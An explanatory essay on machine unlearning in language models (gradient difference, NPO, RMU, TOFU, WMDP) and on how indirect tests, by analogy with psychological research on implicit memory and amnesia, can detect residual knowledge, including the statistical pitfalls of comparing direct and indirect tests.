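# Detecting Residual Knowledge in Unlearned Language Models with Indirect Tests

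## What unlearning does, and what it means for knowledge to remain

Machine unlearning is further training or editing that aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the data might be one person's private details, the text of a novel, or advice on growing a dangerous virus. After unlearning, a model usually stops giving the targeted facts when someone asks for them. It is harder to establish whether the model still contains them. That requires indirect evidence, like the evidence psychologists collect from people who cannot recall something they once learned.

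### How a language model holds a fact

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes this in two steps. First, successive layers of the model turn the preceding text into a long list of numbers, called the internal representation or activations. Then an output step turns that list into probabilities. The arithmetic in every layer depends on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. During training, a program feeds the model text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable.

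Facts get into the weights as a by-product of this training. Suppose the training text states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist. After enough repetitions, the model gives "florist" a high probability when the preceding words are about Basil's father. No single place in the weights holds that sentence. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns policymakers that an engineer can delete a row from a database but has no clean way to find and delete one training example in a model.

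Researchers usually report token probabilities as natural logarithms, in units called nats. Certainty is 0 nats, an even chance is −0.69, one chance in twelve is about −2.5, and every drop of 2.3 nats divides the probability by ten. The log-probability of a multi-token answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. These probabilities give far more information than the reply. In many tests the model prints only the most probable token at each step. "Florist" could therefore drop from first place to second and disappear from the reply, while remaining thousands of times more probable than it would be in a model never trained on text about Basil.

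Developers have legal and safety reasons to remove facts from a model. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on that data, though Bogen and colleagues describe this reading as unsettled. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) add the concerns that a model could reproduce copyrighted books or help somebody overcome an obstacle to making a biological weapon.

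The straightforward remedy is to discard the model and train a new one in the same way without the offending data. The new model is the never-taught reference, which papers also call the retrained, retain-only, gold or oracle model. Retraining a large model for every deletion request is far too expensive, so most unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model's weights, using a forget set (the material to unlearn) and a retain set (material the model should keep). These methods succeed to the extent that the resulting model resembles the never-taught reference.

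### Three ways to unlearn

Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. The training loss is the average negative log-probability of each token in the correct answer, so a low loss means the model gives the right answer readily. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write the quantity to minimise as

L = −L(forget set) + L(retain set).

At each step, the program takes one question-answer pair from the forget set and a random pair from the retain set. It calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the two losses, then adjusts the weights to make the first answer less probable and the second more probable. This can damage the model because the forget loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues showed that the push on an answer stays at about full strength even after the model has stopped giving it, until the model produces gibberish, which they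 call catastrophic collapse. The retain term slows this collapse but does not prevent it. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to unlearn 5% of their invented authors, answers about the retained authors also became much worse. Answers about real authors suffered less, and general knowledge hardly changed.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It borrows from preference training, in which a model sees pairs of replies, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and learns to favour the former. NPO keeps only the rejected half and puts the forget-set answers there. If p is the probability the model now gives to such an answer, and p₀ the probability the original model gave it, the loss for that answer is

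(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a setting the developer chooses. Working out the gradient gives the same push as before, multiplied by a weight of 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). This weight is 1 at the start, when p equals p₀, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the method eases off on items that it has already dealt with. How soon it eases off is another matter. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, set β to 0.1, and at that value an answer has to lose 20 nats before the weight drops to about a quarter. NPO is gentler than gradient difference, but nothing in it aims at the probability a never-taught model would give, and it can carry an answer well past that level. It is normally combined with a retain term. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting models reply to forgotten questions in fluent sentences of the usual shape with the wrong details in them.

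The third method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activations instead of directly targeting its output probabilities. The developer picks a layer and draws a random direction. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) writes the target activation as cu, where u is a random unit vector and c is a fixed coefficient. For tokens in the forget text, training penalises the distance between the activations at that layer and cu. For tokens in the retain text, it penalises any departure from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Only some of the weights need to change. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer, the set of trainable layers and the coefficient as separate hyperparameters.

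Shkabrii and colleagues explain the effect with the example of Basil, whose mother was a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same vector whether the question is about the florist or the game developer, so the model has to answer both the same way. In a test on made-up people, they used RMU to unlearn occupations while trying to keep university majors, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%.

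### TOFU and WMDP

Much of the research uses one of two sets of questions. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Maini and colleagues, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote the biographies from attributes the researchers had fixed beforehand, such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations. Without these, it produced many authors who were born around 1975 and had "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors and then tries to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them.

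Because the authors are invented, no earlier training text mentions them, so the experimenter knows exactly where the model got its facts. Fine-tuning a second copy on only the retained authors also gives a reference model that was never taught the facts to be forgotten, and takes little computation. TOFU's main score for forgetting depends on that reference. For each question, it takes the model's probabilities for a reworded correct answer (that Carmen Montenegro mostly writes historical fiction) and for several false answers in the same wording (such as that she mostly writes romance), and computes the ratio of false to true. A statistical test then checks whether the ratios from the unlearned model and the reference could come from the same distribution. None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried both passed this test and left the model usable.

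*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of roughly 4,000 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, fields where dangerous knowledge is a real concern. The questions are a proxy because publishing a list of truly dangerous facts would help the wrong people. Specialists instead wrote questions on material that leads up to such facts, lies near them or forms one component of them. Random guessing would score 25%. Using a forerunner of RMU, Li and colleagues lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, while its score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points.

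WMDP has no never-taught reference. The model learned its virology during its original training, from an unknown number of documents, and nobody is going to repeat that training without them. Evaluators have to compare against chance performance instead, which is a weaker standard because a model with no specialist training in virology may still rule out an implausible option or two. TOFU allows a clean comparison with a never-taught model, but a few passes of fine-tuning on invented biographies may not establish facts in a model the way training on years of internet text does.

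### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues point out that "unlearning" now refers both to taking the influence of data out of a model and to keeping certain content out of its replies. In their view, most methods for language models pursue the second aim and are closer to alignment, the training that shapes a chatbot's behavior, than to forgetting. They use "removal" mainly for retraining without the data. For individual facts, it helps to define removal as leaving no information about the fact in the weights, and suppression as leaving the information there but stopping the model from expressing it. Residual knowledge is this remaining information.

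Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turn this into mathematics. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training, and U the unlearning procedure. Since the training text contains the answer, θ depends on Y. The procedure has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

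Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, which is 1948. They imagine a second world where it was founded a year later and every book and website gives 1949. A model is trained in each world, and both models go through the same unlearning procedure. An investigator with unlimited time and skill then receives the weights of one model and has to guess which year it was trained on. If the procedure removed the fact, the investigator can do no better than chance. The two sets of weights may still differ because of randomness in training, but not because of the date. If the investigator does even slightly better than chance, some of the fact has survived.

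Under this definition, suppressing an answer too much fails as surely as suppressing it too little, because both reveal the answer. A procedure that lowers the probability of "1948" will lower that of "1949" in the other world. If it goes too far, an investigator can find the answer by looking for the year with a suspiciously low probability. A method that needs the answer in order to suppress it, as gradient difference and NPO both do, therefore has to avoid leaving traces of that suppression in the weights.

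Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history can rule out that the World Health Organization was founded a million years ago, and no sensible unlearning procedure would try to remove that ability. The never-taught reference has the same limitation. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without somebody's phone number can still produce it, because the model has seen many other phone numbers. They also note that a developer who wants to remove "Spiderman" from the training data must decide whether photographs of children in Halloween costumes count. This problem hardly arises for the birth city of an invented person, but it does for hazardous biology, where much of what a model would need for an answer may follow from things the developer means to keep.

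Mutual information is also hard to measure in practice. It is defined over all the models that training might have produced under different answers, but an auditor normally has one model and one answer, so any test only estimates it. If a test recovers many unguessable facts, the information must have been there, but a test that recovers nothing may just be a poor test. Deeb and Roger estimate mutual information by retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

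### Why a wrong answer settles so little

Shkabrii and colleagues print three models' replies to a question about the occupations of Basil's parents. The original model answers with the florist and the game developer. The reference model, which was never taught about Basil, gives a doctor and a military officer. A model unlearned with the researchers' own method gives an actor and a professor of literature. Its answer is wrong but as fluent as the reference model's, which is what a developer would hope for. But the model would give the same reply if its weights still held "florist" and unlearning had only made "actor" more likely than "florist". Maini and colleagues call this possibility an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model starts to answer incorrectly while the probability of the true answer stays the same.

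A model may give a wrong answer after unlearning because the fact is hidden, because it was removed, or because the model never learned it. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, Zephyr's original scores on WMDP imply that it knew the answers to about 54% of the biology questions and only 24% of the cybersecurity ones, so many of its errors after unlearning concern facts it never knew. Replies alone do not distinguish these cases, and Kaleem found that they failed to separate models with deliberately hidden facts from models that never had them. Hiding is also a realistic possibility. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 publicly released models that had undergone unlearning on TOFU and found that most kept the forgotten authors more accessible in their internal states than a reference model that was never taught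 about them.

A direct test asks for the fact itself, such as the occupation of Basil's father. An indirect test does not ask for the fact, but its result would change if the model held it. For instance, one could teach the model again that the father was a florist and count the training steps. A model that was never taught about Basil will also learn this eventually, so the count means little unless it is compared with that model's count, just as replies must be compared with that model's replies. Researchers have developed four families of indirect test: measuring how fast a model relearns forgotten material, giving it cues or fragments to complete, reading the probability it gives to the forgotten answer, and searching its internal states for that answer.

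## Experiments on people who show memory without recalling

Psychologists have measured memory indirectly since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus relearned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort his earlier learning saved. Most of the later methods grew out of research on amnesia that began in the late 1960s. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988) explain that a test is direct or indirect depending on its instructions. The instructions for a direct test refer to an event in the person's past, for example by asking which words they saw that morning, while an indirect test might ask them to read a briefly flashed word without mentioning the earlier event. Many psychologists call these explicit and implicit tests. Schacter (1987) cautions that the term "implicit memory" describes only a person's experience of benefiting from something without recollecting it, and does not imply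 a second memory store.

### Amnesic patients, fragments and stems

People with the amnesic syndrome perceive, talk and reason normally but cannot recollect recent events, usually because of damage to the inner temporal lobes or to structures near the centre of the brain. Clinicians noticed early on that events these patients had forgotten could still affect them. In 1911 Édouard Claparède described a woman who refused to shake his hand after he had pricked her with a pin, though she did not remember the pin. Nearly all the early evidence consisted of observations like this one, without a comparison group.

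Warrington and Weiskrantz (1968) used incomplete pictures and words in *New Method of Testing Long-term Retention with Special Reference to Amnesic Patients*. In the picture version, which Macmillan's *Gollin Figure Test* illustrates, a person sees a series of drawings of one object, from a few scattered lines to the whole outline, and names the object as early as possible. Most people need several drawings the first time and fewer when they return to the series later, as do amnesic patients who do not recall taking the test. With words, the patients often did not remember seeing any list and treated the fragments as a "guessing game", but they guessed the words they had studied.

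Two years later the same researchers ran a fuller comparison in *Amnesic syndrome* (1970), which Roediger (1990) uses as his reference experiment in a review also titled *Implicit Memory*. Four amnesic patients and 16 control patients without brain damage studied words and then took four tests. In the two direct tests, they wrote down as many of the words as they could and picked out the studied words from a mixture of old and new ones. In the two indirect tests, they named words whose letters the experimenters had partly erased and completed three-letter stems, such as "tab" for "table". The researchers chose words that people could not identify from the fragments without having studied them, so a correct answer was good evidence of memory. The controls did better on both direct tests. On the indirect tests the two groups did about equally well, and the controls' slight lead in stem completion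 was not statistically significant. Four patients are too few to establish that two groups are equal, but other laboratories repeated the result many times with different patients and tasks.

Some laboratories, however, found that amnesic patients did worse than controls even with fragments. Graf, Squire and Mandler (1984) found a likely reason. They gave amnesic patients and controls the same word stems under two instructions. The patients did worse than the controls when asked to use each stem to remember a word from the list, but both groups produced studied words at comparable rates when asked for the first word that came to mind. Since the stems were the same, the difference had to come from what people were trying to do with them. A control who treats the stems as hints can recall words deliberately, which the patient cannot do, and a supposedly indirect test then partly measures recall.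 A 1973 experiment had already shown the same pattern with category names. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia linked to alcoholism, did as well as controls when naming the first member of a category that came to mind, but worse when trying to remember members from the list.

Some of these effects last longer than others. In Graf, Squire and Mandler's experiment, the advantage for studied words disappeared within a few hours. McAndrews, Glisky and Schacter gave severely amnesic patients puzzling sentences, such as "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped", with the clue that made sense of them ("parachute"). After a single exposure, the patients were much better at producing the right clues, and the benefit was still robust a week later, though they did not remember the sentences. When a test finds no memory after a day, the result may therefore depend more on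 the chosen task than on the patient.

### Word fragments over a week

Healthy people show similar dissociations. Tulving, Schacter and Stark (1982), in *Priming Effects in Word-Fragment Completion Are Independent of Recognition Memory*, showed 24 people 96 words, mostly uncommon ones of seven or eight letters, for five seconds each. They tested half the words an hour later and the rest after seven days, each time mixed with an equal number of new words. In the recognition test, people marked which words had been on the list. In the other test, they filled in fragments such as A – – A – – I N, each with only one solution (here "assassin").

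Some fragments are easier than others, so every word served equally often as a studied word and as a new one across participants. The completion rate for new words measures how often people solve a fragment without having studied the word. It serves the same purpose as a never-taught reference. The figures below come from the first test people took on each set of words.

| | After 1 hour | After 7 days |
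|---|---|---|
| Studied words that people recognised | 78% | 58% |
| New words that people wrongly "recognised" | 23% | 33% |
| Fragments of studied words completed | 47% | 46% |
| Fragments of new words completed | 30% | 32% |

In recognition, the gap between studied and new words shrank from 56 percentage points to 24. In fragment completion, it went from 17 points to 14, which Tulving and colleagues treat as no change.

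Tulving and colleagues also compared the two tests word by word. An hour after study, people who took the recognition test first went on to complete 65% of the fragments for studied words they had just recognised, and 63% for studied words they had just failed to recognise. Remembering seeing a word therefore barely predicted whether someone could complete it. This evidence is weakened by the recognition sheet, which had just shown people every word in full. That alone raised completion of unstudied words from about 31% to 54%. When the tests were given in the opposite order, the results were related. After an hour, people recognised 88% of the studied words they had completed and 71% of those they had not. Tulving and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice people got by completing a word. The difference in forgetting over the week is the stronger result, because it does not depend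 on these word-by-word comparisons.

### Perceptual identification and fluency

Jacoby and Dallas (1981) used perceptual identification, a task in which a complete word appears for about 30 milliseconds and the person tries to read it. Studied words are easier to read than new ones, and the experimenter measures the benefit either by how many more words the person reads correctly or by how much less exposure time they need.

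Before this test, Jacoby and Dallas asked people questions about the words. Some questions concerned a word's meaning, and others only whether it contained a particular letter. Thinking about meaning led to much better recognition later, as many earlier experiments would predict, but both kinds of question improved identification about equally. When people heard the words at study and saw them at test, most of the identification benefit vanished, while recognition hardly suffered.

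Fluency is psychologists' term for how easily someone processes an item, and Jacoby and Dallas's task became a standard way to measure it. People also seem to use fluency to judge whether they have seen something before. Johnston, Dark and Jacoby (1985) found that people were more likely to think a word had appeared earlier in the experiment if they identified it quickly. But fluency depends on much besides the study list. A common word is easy to read whether or not it was on the list, so a measurement is of little use without the same word's fluency in people who did not study it. The probability a language model gives to an answer also depends on more than whether the model was trained on the material, so it needs to be compared with the probability from a model that was not.

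Jacoby then got opposite results from the two tests in a 1983 experiment. Students read a word alone ("cold"), read it beside its opposite ("hot–cold"), or produced it from the opposite ("hot–???"). They recognised the words they had produced best and the words they had read alone worst. On the identification test, this order was exactly reversed. Experimenters who gave only one test would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which words left the stronger memory, depending on which test they chose.

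### Posthypnotic amnesia

In most of these experiments, researchers cannot independently check how much of the lost memory remains. Posthypnotic amnesia comes closer to allowing such a check. A hypnotist tells a person that, after waking, they will not remember certain material until they receive a signal, such as a hand clap. Some highly hypnotisable people then fail to recall the material. After the signal they can recall it without studying it again, so it must have been in memory all along.

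Indirect tests detect the memory during posthypnotic amnesia. According to the International Society of Hypnosis' *Posthypnotic amnesia*, the suggestion to forget leaves intact savings in relearning, practice effects and several kinds of priming. Kihlstrom (1980) found that people who could not recall a word list still tended to produce its words when he asked for associations or members of a category. The forgetting can also be selective. Mendelsohn and colleagues (2008) showed people a documentary, then a week later hypnotised them in a brain scanner and suggested that they forget it. People susceptible to hypnosis did worse on questions about the film's content but not about the circumstances in which they had watched it.

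Researchers disagree about whether these people are unable to retrieve the words, make little effort to, push them out of mind, or decline to report them. Kihlstrom, Evans and colleagues (1980) gave 488 people one of four kinds of instruction meant to break the amnesia. The instructions mainly affected people of low or moderate hypnotisability who had not met the criterion for amnesia. If low effort or reluctance explained the whole effect, we would expect the instructions to work on the strongly amnesic people too. Experiments with people told to fake amnesia also suggest that low effort or reluctance is not the whole explanation. The International Society of Hypnosis reports that hints and recognition tests somewhat improve the memory of hypnotised people but do not improve the scores of those who are faking.

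Spanos, Radtke and Dubreuil (1982), as described by Smith and Oakley (2013), produced the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with Kihlstrom's view. They repeated his experiment with his original wording and got his result. They then told a second group that they would be unable to recall "or think of" the words. Among very highly suggestible people, priming was significantly lower in this group than in the first. On a sceptical reading, people were following the suggestion as they understood it, and the first wording had not told them to keep the words out of an association task. The result also fits a real block on retrieval whose extent depends on the wording. In either case, the drop in priming could not mean that the words had left memory, since only the suggestion had changed.

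Smith (1998) also argued that people respond to what a situation seems to demand. In an earlier study, hypnotising people a second time had not lifted their amnesia. Their recall fell when they came out of hypnosis again, while recall rose in people who were not re-hypnotised. Smith suspected that a mismatch between the states in which people learned and were tested acted as a cue to forget more. He had people memorise a list either before or after a hypnotic induction and then suggested amnesia. As he expected, those who learned the list before the induction recalled fewer words. In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, Kihlstrom rejects the idea that posthypnotic amnesia is merely a stronger form of ordinary thought suppression. The dispute is about why people do not report the words, and both sides can accept that the words are still in memory.

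### Separate systems or different processes

The oldest explanation of all these results was that a memory can influence behaviour even if it is too weak to reach awareness. Schacter rejected it because some conditions change recall greatly without affecting priming, which should not happen if the tests differ only in sensitivity. By the late 1980s most researchers favoured one of two other explanations, though later single-system models have revived a version of the weak-memory idea.

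The first explanation is that the brain has separate memory systems. In Larry Squire's version, a declarative system stores facts and events that people can put into words, while a procedural system supports skills, habits and priming. Amnesia damages the declarative system but spares the procedural one. Tulving and Schacter (1990), in *Priming and Human Memory Systems*, argued that priming instead belongs to a third system, which helps people identify objects they perceive.

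Roediger defended the second explanation, that direct and indirect tests call for different mental operations. People do better on a test the more it repeats the operations they used in learning. Recall and recognition rely mainly on meaning, so thinking about a word's meaning at study helps, whereas reading a flashed word or filling in a fragment relies on the word's appearance, so having seen it helps. This explains Jacoby's reversal without a second memory system, because a student who produces "cold" from "hot" thinks about the meaning of "cold" but doesn't see the word during study.

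Most experiments could not separate these explanations, because their direct tests relied on meaning and their indirect tests on appearance. Blaxton (1989) had participants either read a word such as "treason" or produce it from the clue "espionage" and the first letter "t". She then added two tests to the standard pair of free recall and fragment completion. One was a direct test based on appearance, in which people used a lookalike word ("treasure") to recall a word from the list. The other was an indirect test based on meaning, with general-knowledge questions such as what crime the Rosenbergs were executed for. Reading gave better results on both tests that relied on appearance, and producing the word gave better results on both that relied on meaning. This is evidence against the systems account, under which the two direct tests should have shown the same pattern.

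That favours Roediger's account for healthy people, but he conceded that it explains amnesia less well. If patients had lost only the operations that deal with meaning, they should show no priming on tests of meaning, but they do, for example when naming members of a category. Defenders of separate systems could also explain Blaxton's results, but only by adding systems. Roediger counted three for priming alone and estimated that the dissociations found in brain-damaged patients might require 20 to 25 in all. Reber (2013) later proposed that implicit memory is the general tendency of brain circuits to change with use, rather than a single system.

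The choice between the two accounts affects what a positive indirect test would mean for unlearning. If recall and priming use the same record by different routes, a better cue might let a person state a memory that shows up in priming, but if they use separate stores, that might never be possible. Schacter notes that healthy people who complete a stem with a studied word can usually remember studying it when asked, whereas a severely amnesic patient cannot under any circumstances. Similarly, an indirect test could detect residual knowledge in a language model even if that knowledge can't be recovered as an answer.

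### Where the comparison with unlearning fails

Amnesic patients mostly fail to form new memories that they can recall. Their brain damage came before they saw the word list, so they could never have recalled it an hour later. An unlearned model, however, gave the answer readily before a developer trained it not to. Good priming in patients shows that some learning can take place without recall, but it doesn't show what survives when someone tries to remove an existing memory.

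The tests also measure different things. A patient who cannot say whether "table" was on the list still knows the word but lacks the memory of an event. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) taught amnesic patients invented facts about people, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman. The patients learned some of the facts but could not remember that anyone had just told them. In memory research this is a striking dissociation between knowing a fact and remembering its source, but a model that still said Basil's father was a florist, and could not say where it had learned this, would have failed to unlearn.

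Much of the evidence for normal priming in amnesia comes from words the patients had known for decades. Studying a list may do little more than temporarily activate this existing knowledge, and Schacter considers this explanation alongside the other two. Results with new material are mixed. Some patients show no priming for made-up words, while others show priming for new pairings of familiar words. In *Impaired Implicit Memory for Gist Information in Amnesia*, Verfaellie, Page and colleagues showed people sets of words related to a theme word that was not on the list. Amnesic patients completed stems normally for the words they had seen, but showed less memory than controls for the missing theme word. So normal priming for particular words does not guarantee that the patient has kept what those words had in common. The fictitious authors in TOFU are entirely new material, so experiments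 with familiar words are a poor guide to how facts about them persist.

Posthypnotic amnesia is a closer parallel to unlearning. The person learns the material and can recall it, then loses access to a chosen part of it because of another person's suggestion. In Spanos's experiment, the wording of the suggestion affected which tests still showed the memory, and the choice of training target could plausibly do the same in a model. Instructed forgetting is also a close parallel. An experimenter tells people who have studied a list that they can forget it, and they later recall less of it than people told to remember it. Both procedures, like unlearning, act on memories that have already formed.

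However, neither procedure alters what the person has learned the way unlearning alters a model's weights. Gradient difference or NPO may destroy part of a fact and hide the rest, and the developer has no prearranged signal to bring back the hidden part.

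## What a gap between a direct and an indirect test can prove

If a person fails a direct test of memory and passes an indirect one, the two results alone do not prove that they have a memory they cannot access. The direct test may be less sensitive, or the experimenter may have given it to too few people to detect a small effect. Psychologists have found these and other mistakes in many published experiments, and anyone who audits an unlearned model for residual knowledge can make them too.

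### Tests of unequal sensitivity

A person may fail at free recall but succeed at stem completion just because stems are easier, even if both tests draw on the same weak memory. In *Using direct and indirect measures to study perception without awareness*, Reingold and Merikle (1988) proposed a fairer comparison, in which the two tests differ only in their instructions. People told to use what they remember should use it at least as well as people whose instructions never mention memory. If the indirect test still separates old items from new ones better, its advantage must come from information that people cannot use on purpose. When they examined one published advantage for an indirect test, it reversed under comparable conditions.

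In 1991 the same researchers reported an indirect test that was more sensitive than the direct one. Participants saw pairs of words and named the one that a cue pointed to. Later they saw the uncued words mixed with new words, all against a patterned background. The direct task was to judge whether each word was old or new, and the indirect task was to judge whether its contrast with the background was high or low. The contrast judgements distinguished the uncued words from new ones better than the memory judgements did. *On the status of unconscious memory* (Berry, Shanks and Henson, 2006) reports four experiments with this design, and the indirect task was not more sensitive in any of them. The reasoning behind the comparison still holds, but the 1991 evidence for unconscious memory looks doubtful.

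Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set two conditions for any claim that people have learned something unconsciously. Under the information criterion, the test of awareness must measure knowledge of the same information that improved people's performance. Under the sensitivity criterion, the test must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much as the performance test does.

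Shanks and St. John applied both criteria to an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues (1987), in which people pressed a button to show which quadrant of a screen contained a target. In every run of seven trials, the positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined the position on trial 7. Over thousands of runs, people became faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the rule changed, yet none of them could state any part of the rule as the experimenters had defined it. Shanks and St. John pointed out that people could speed up without knowing the whole rule. When the target was in a given quadrant on trial 6, it was twice as likely to appear next in two of the quadrants as in the other two. A person who had noticed only that would respond faster and still count as unaware, which violates the information criterion. The experiment probably violated the sensitivity criterion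 too, because people had every cue from training in front of them when their speed was measured, but not when they described the rule.

An auditor makes the sensitivity mistake by asking a model one question in one wording, recording only its most probable reply, and comparing that reply with an indirect test that uses thousands of internal numbers. The information mistake would be to treat a raised probability for "florist" as knowledge of the father's job when the model has kept only a loose association between Basil and flowers.

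### A significant result beside a non-significant one

Many experiments on unconscious perception use the same method. People guess the category of a briefly flashed picture or word, and their guesses do not differ significantly from chance. Yet the flashed item has a highly significant effect on how fast they respond to something else. The researchers conclude that the item influenced people more than they could report. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (Meyen, Zerweck et al., 2020) shows that this conclusion does not follow, because the researchers never compare the two results with each other.

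They illustrate the error with birth weights. Newborn girls weigh slightly less than boys, but the two ranges overlap so much that somebody who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55% of the time. That looks like a poor result on a direct test. If the same person instead reports the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, and an experimenter averages each group, the difference between the averages will be nearly ten times its standard error. That looks like an excellent result on an indirect test. Both results rest on the same information, but the experimenter scored single guesses in the first case and compared averages over thousands of babies in the second.

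The remedy is to put both tests on one scale. Meyen and colleagues use d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation within a group. If the groups are equally common and their scores follow bell curves, the best possible guesser is right with probability

Φ(d′/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 gives 50%, and the babies' 0.25 gives 55%. To get a d′ from reaction times, the experimenter takes each person's median time, labels every faster trial as one where the flashed item matched the target and every slower trial as one where it did not, and counts the correct labels. An indirect task advantage exists if d′ is higher for the indirect test than for the direct one and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

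Meyen and colleagues repeated the behavioural part of an experiment by Dehaene and colleagues (1998). A number flashed for about 42 milliseconds between two masks, and people then judged whether a second, clearly visible number was larger or smaller than five. On average, they responded in 445 milliseconds when both numbers were on the same side of five and 457 when they were not, a highly significant difference. But matching trials could be identified from these reaction times with only 54.9% accuracy, and people were equally accurate when they guessed directly whether the flashed number was above or below five. With 24 participants and 256 trials each, this direct result was clearly above chance. When the researchers kept only seven participants and 112 trials each, as in one of the original direct tasks, it was no longer significant. The original experiment may therefore have found no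 awareness mainly because it was small.

Meyen and colleagues then used the published statistics to estimate d′ for 15 influential studies, which had claimed an indirect advantage in 44 comparisons. They confirmed the advantage in eight, found the opposite in one and could not decide the other 35, even though they had resolved every doubtful choice in favour of the indirect test. Many of the direct tests were too small to support any conclusion, so the reanalysis removes the evidence for an advantage without showing that none exists. Researchers are right to object that the comparison lacks statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size), but the solution is to collect more trials. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (2026) collected about 500 trials per condition from each person and reported unconscious priming on a common accuracy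 scale.

Low power is also widespread in research on learning. In a contextual cueing experiment, people search for a letter T among Ls, and some of the displays recur without their knowledge. They become faster on the recurring displays but usually seem unable to recognise them afterwards. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 181 results from recognition and similar awareness tests in 73 studies. The original researchers had taken the non-significant results as a sign of unconscious learning. But 21.5% of the results were significant, whereas only around 5% would be significant by chance if people could not recognise the displays. The typical study had 16 participants, which gives a power of about 0.21 for an effect of the average size that Vadillo and colleagues found. That is almost the same as the share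 of significant results. The average effect remained above zero even after they discarded every test that was significant on its own.

The speed effect in these experiments may be large and the recognition effect small because the two tests collect different amounts of data, not because they measure two kinds of knowledge. Vadillo and colleagues note that the speed effect averages over several hundred reaction times, while the recognition test often consists of 24 yes-or-no answers. They simulated people who had learned just two of the 12 recurring displays and guessed at the rest. Such people say "seen before" to 58% of the old displays and 50% of the new ones, a gap that is easy to miss. However, in a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the hypothesis of no awareness against its rival, most of the individual studies supported no awareness, though none did so strongly.

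An unlearning audit can also easily be too small. The smallest forget set in TOFU has 40 questions about two authors. Suppose an auditor turns them into four-choice questions and the model's true accuracy is 35%, ten points above chance. A standard significance test on 40 questions will miss this more than half the time. If the auditor then finds a highly significant effect in the model's probabilities, averaged over many tokens and wordings, the two results together will look like evidence of hidden knowledge, even if the probabilities carry no more information than the replies.

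*Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Streicher, Meyen et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 16 brain-scanning studies and found an indirect advantage in only eight of 80 conditions. Some of these studies measured brain activity with a classifier, a program that learns to tell from the scan which picture a person saw. The classifier sets its threshold and weights using data from the whole experiment, while the person has to answer each trial as it comes. A linear probe on a language model has the same advantage over the model's own replies, because the auditor trains it on labelled answers. Running an identical probe on the never-taught reference shows how much of the probe's success comes from that training.

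### Noise in the indirect test

Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between people or items instead of noise. Buchner and Wippich (2000) compared memory tests and found that some common indirect tests, such as stem completion, were less reliable than recognition tests. They warned that a factor such as old age could then seem to impair recognition but not priming only because noise hid its effect on priming. The same noise could hide a real loss of priming in amnesic patients.

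Noise also makes two tests look unrelated. The correlation that a researcher observes between them is, on average,

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

If recognition has a reliability of 0.5 and priming 0.3, the two tests will correlate at only 0.39 even if they measure exactly the same memory. In a small experiment, that correlation is hard to distinguish from zero. One contextual cueing study reported a correlation of 0.14 between awareness and learning as support for unconscious learning, but Vadillo and colleagues calculated that the data were compatible with any value from −0.42 to 0.62. We should be equally cautious about the near-independence of recognition and fragment completion in Tulving's experiment. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, notes that researchers gave up such tests of independence for similar reasons.

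The indirect tests may not all measure the same thing either. In *Correlational analyses of explicit and implicit memory performance*, 64 people took two direct tests, recall and recognition, and four indirect ones. Scores for completing word fragments and for identifying a blurred word as it gradually became clearer correlated with each other and with both direct tests. Scores for reading a flashed word and for solving anagrams correlated with each other but not with the rest. If a low correlation were enough to prove that two tests measure separate kinds of memory, these results would show that there are two kinds of indirect memory.

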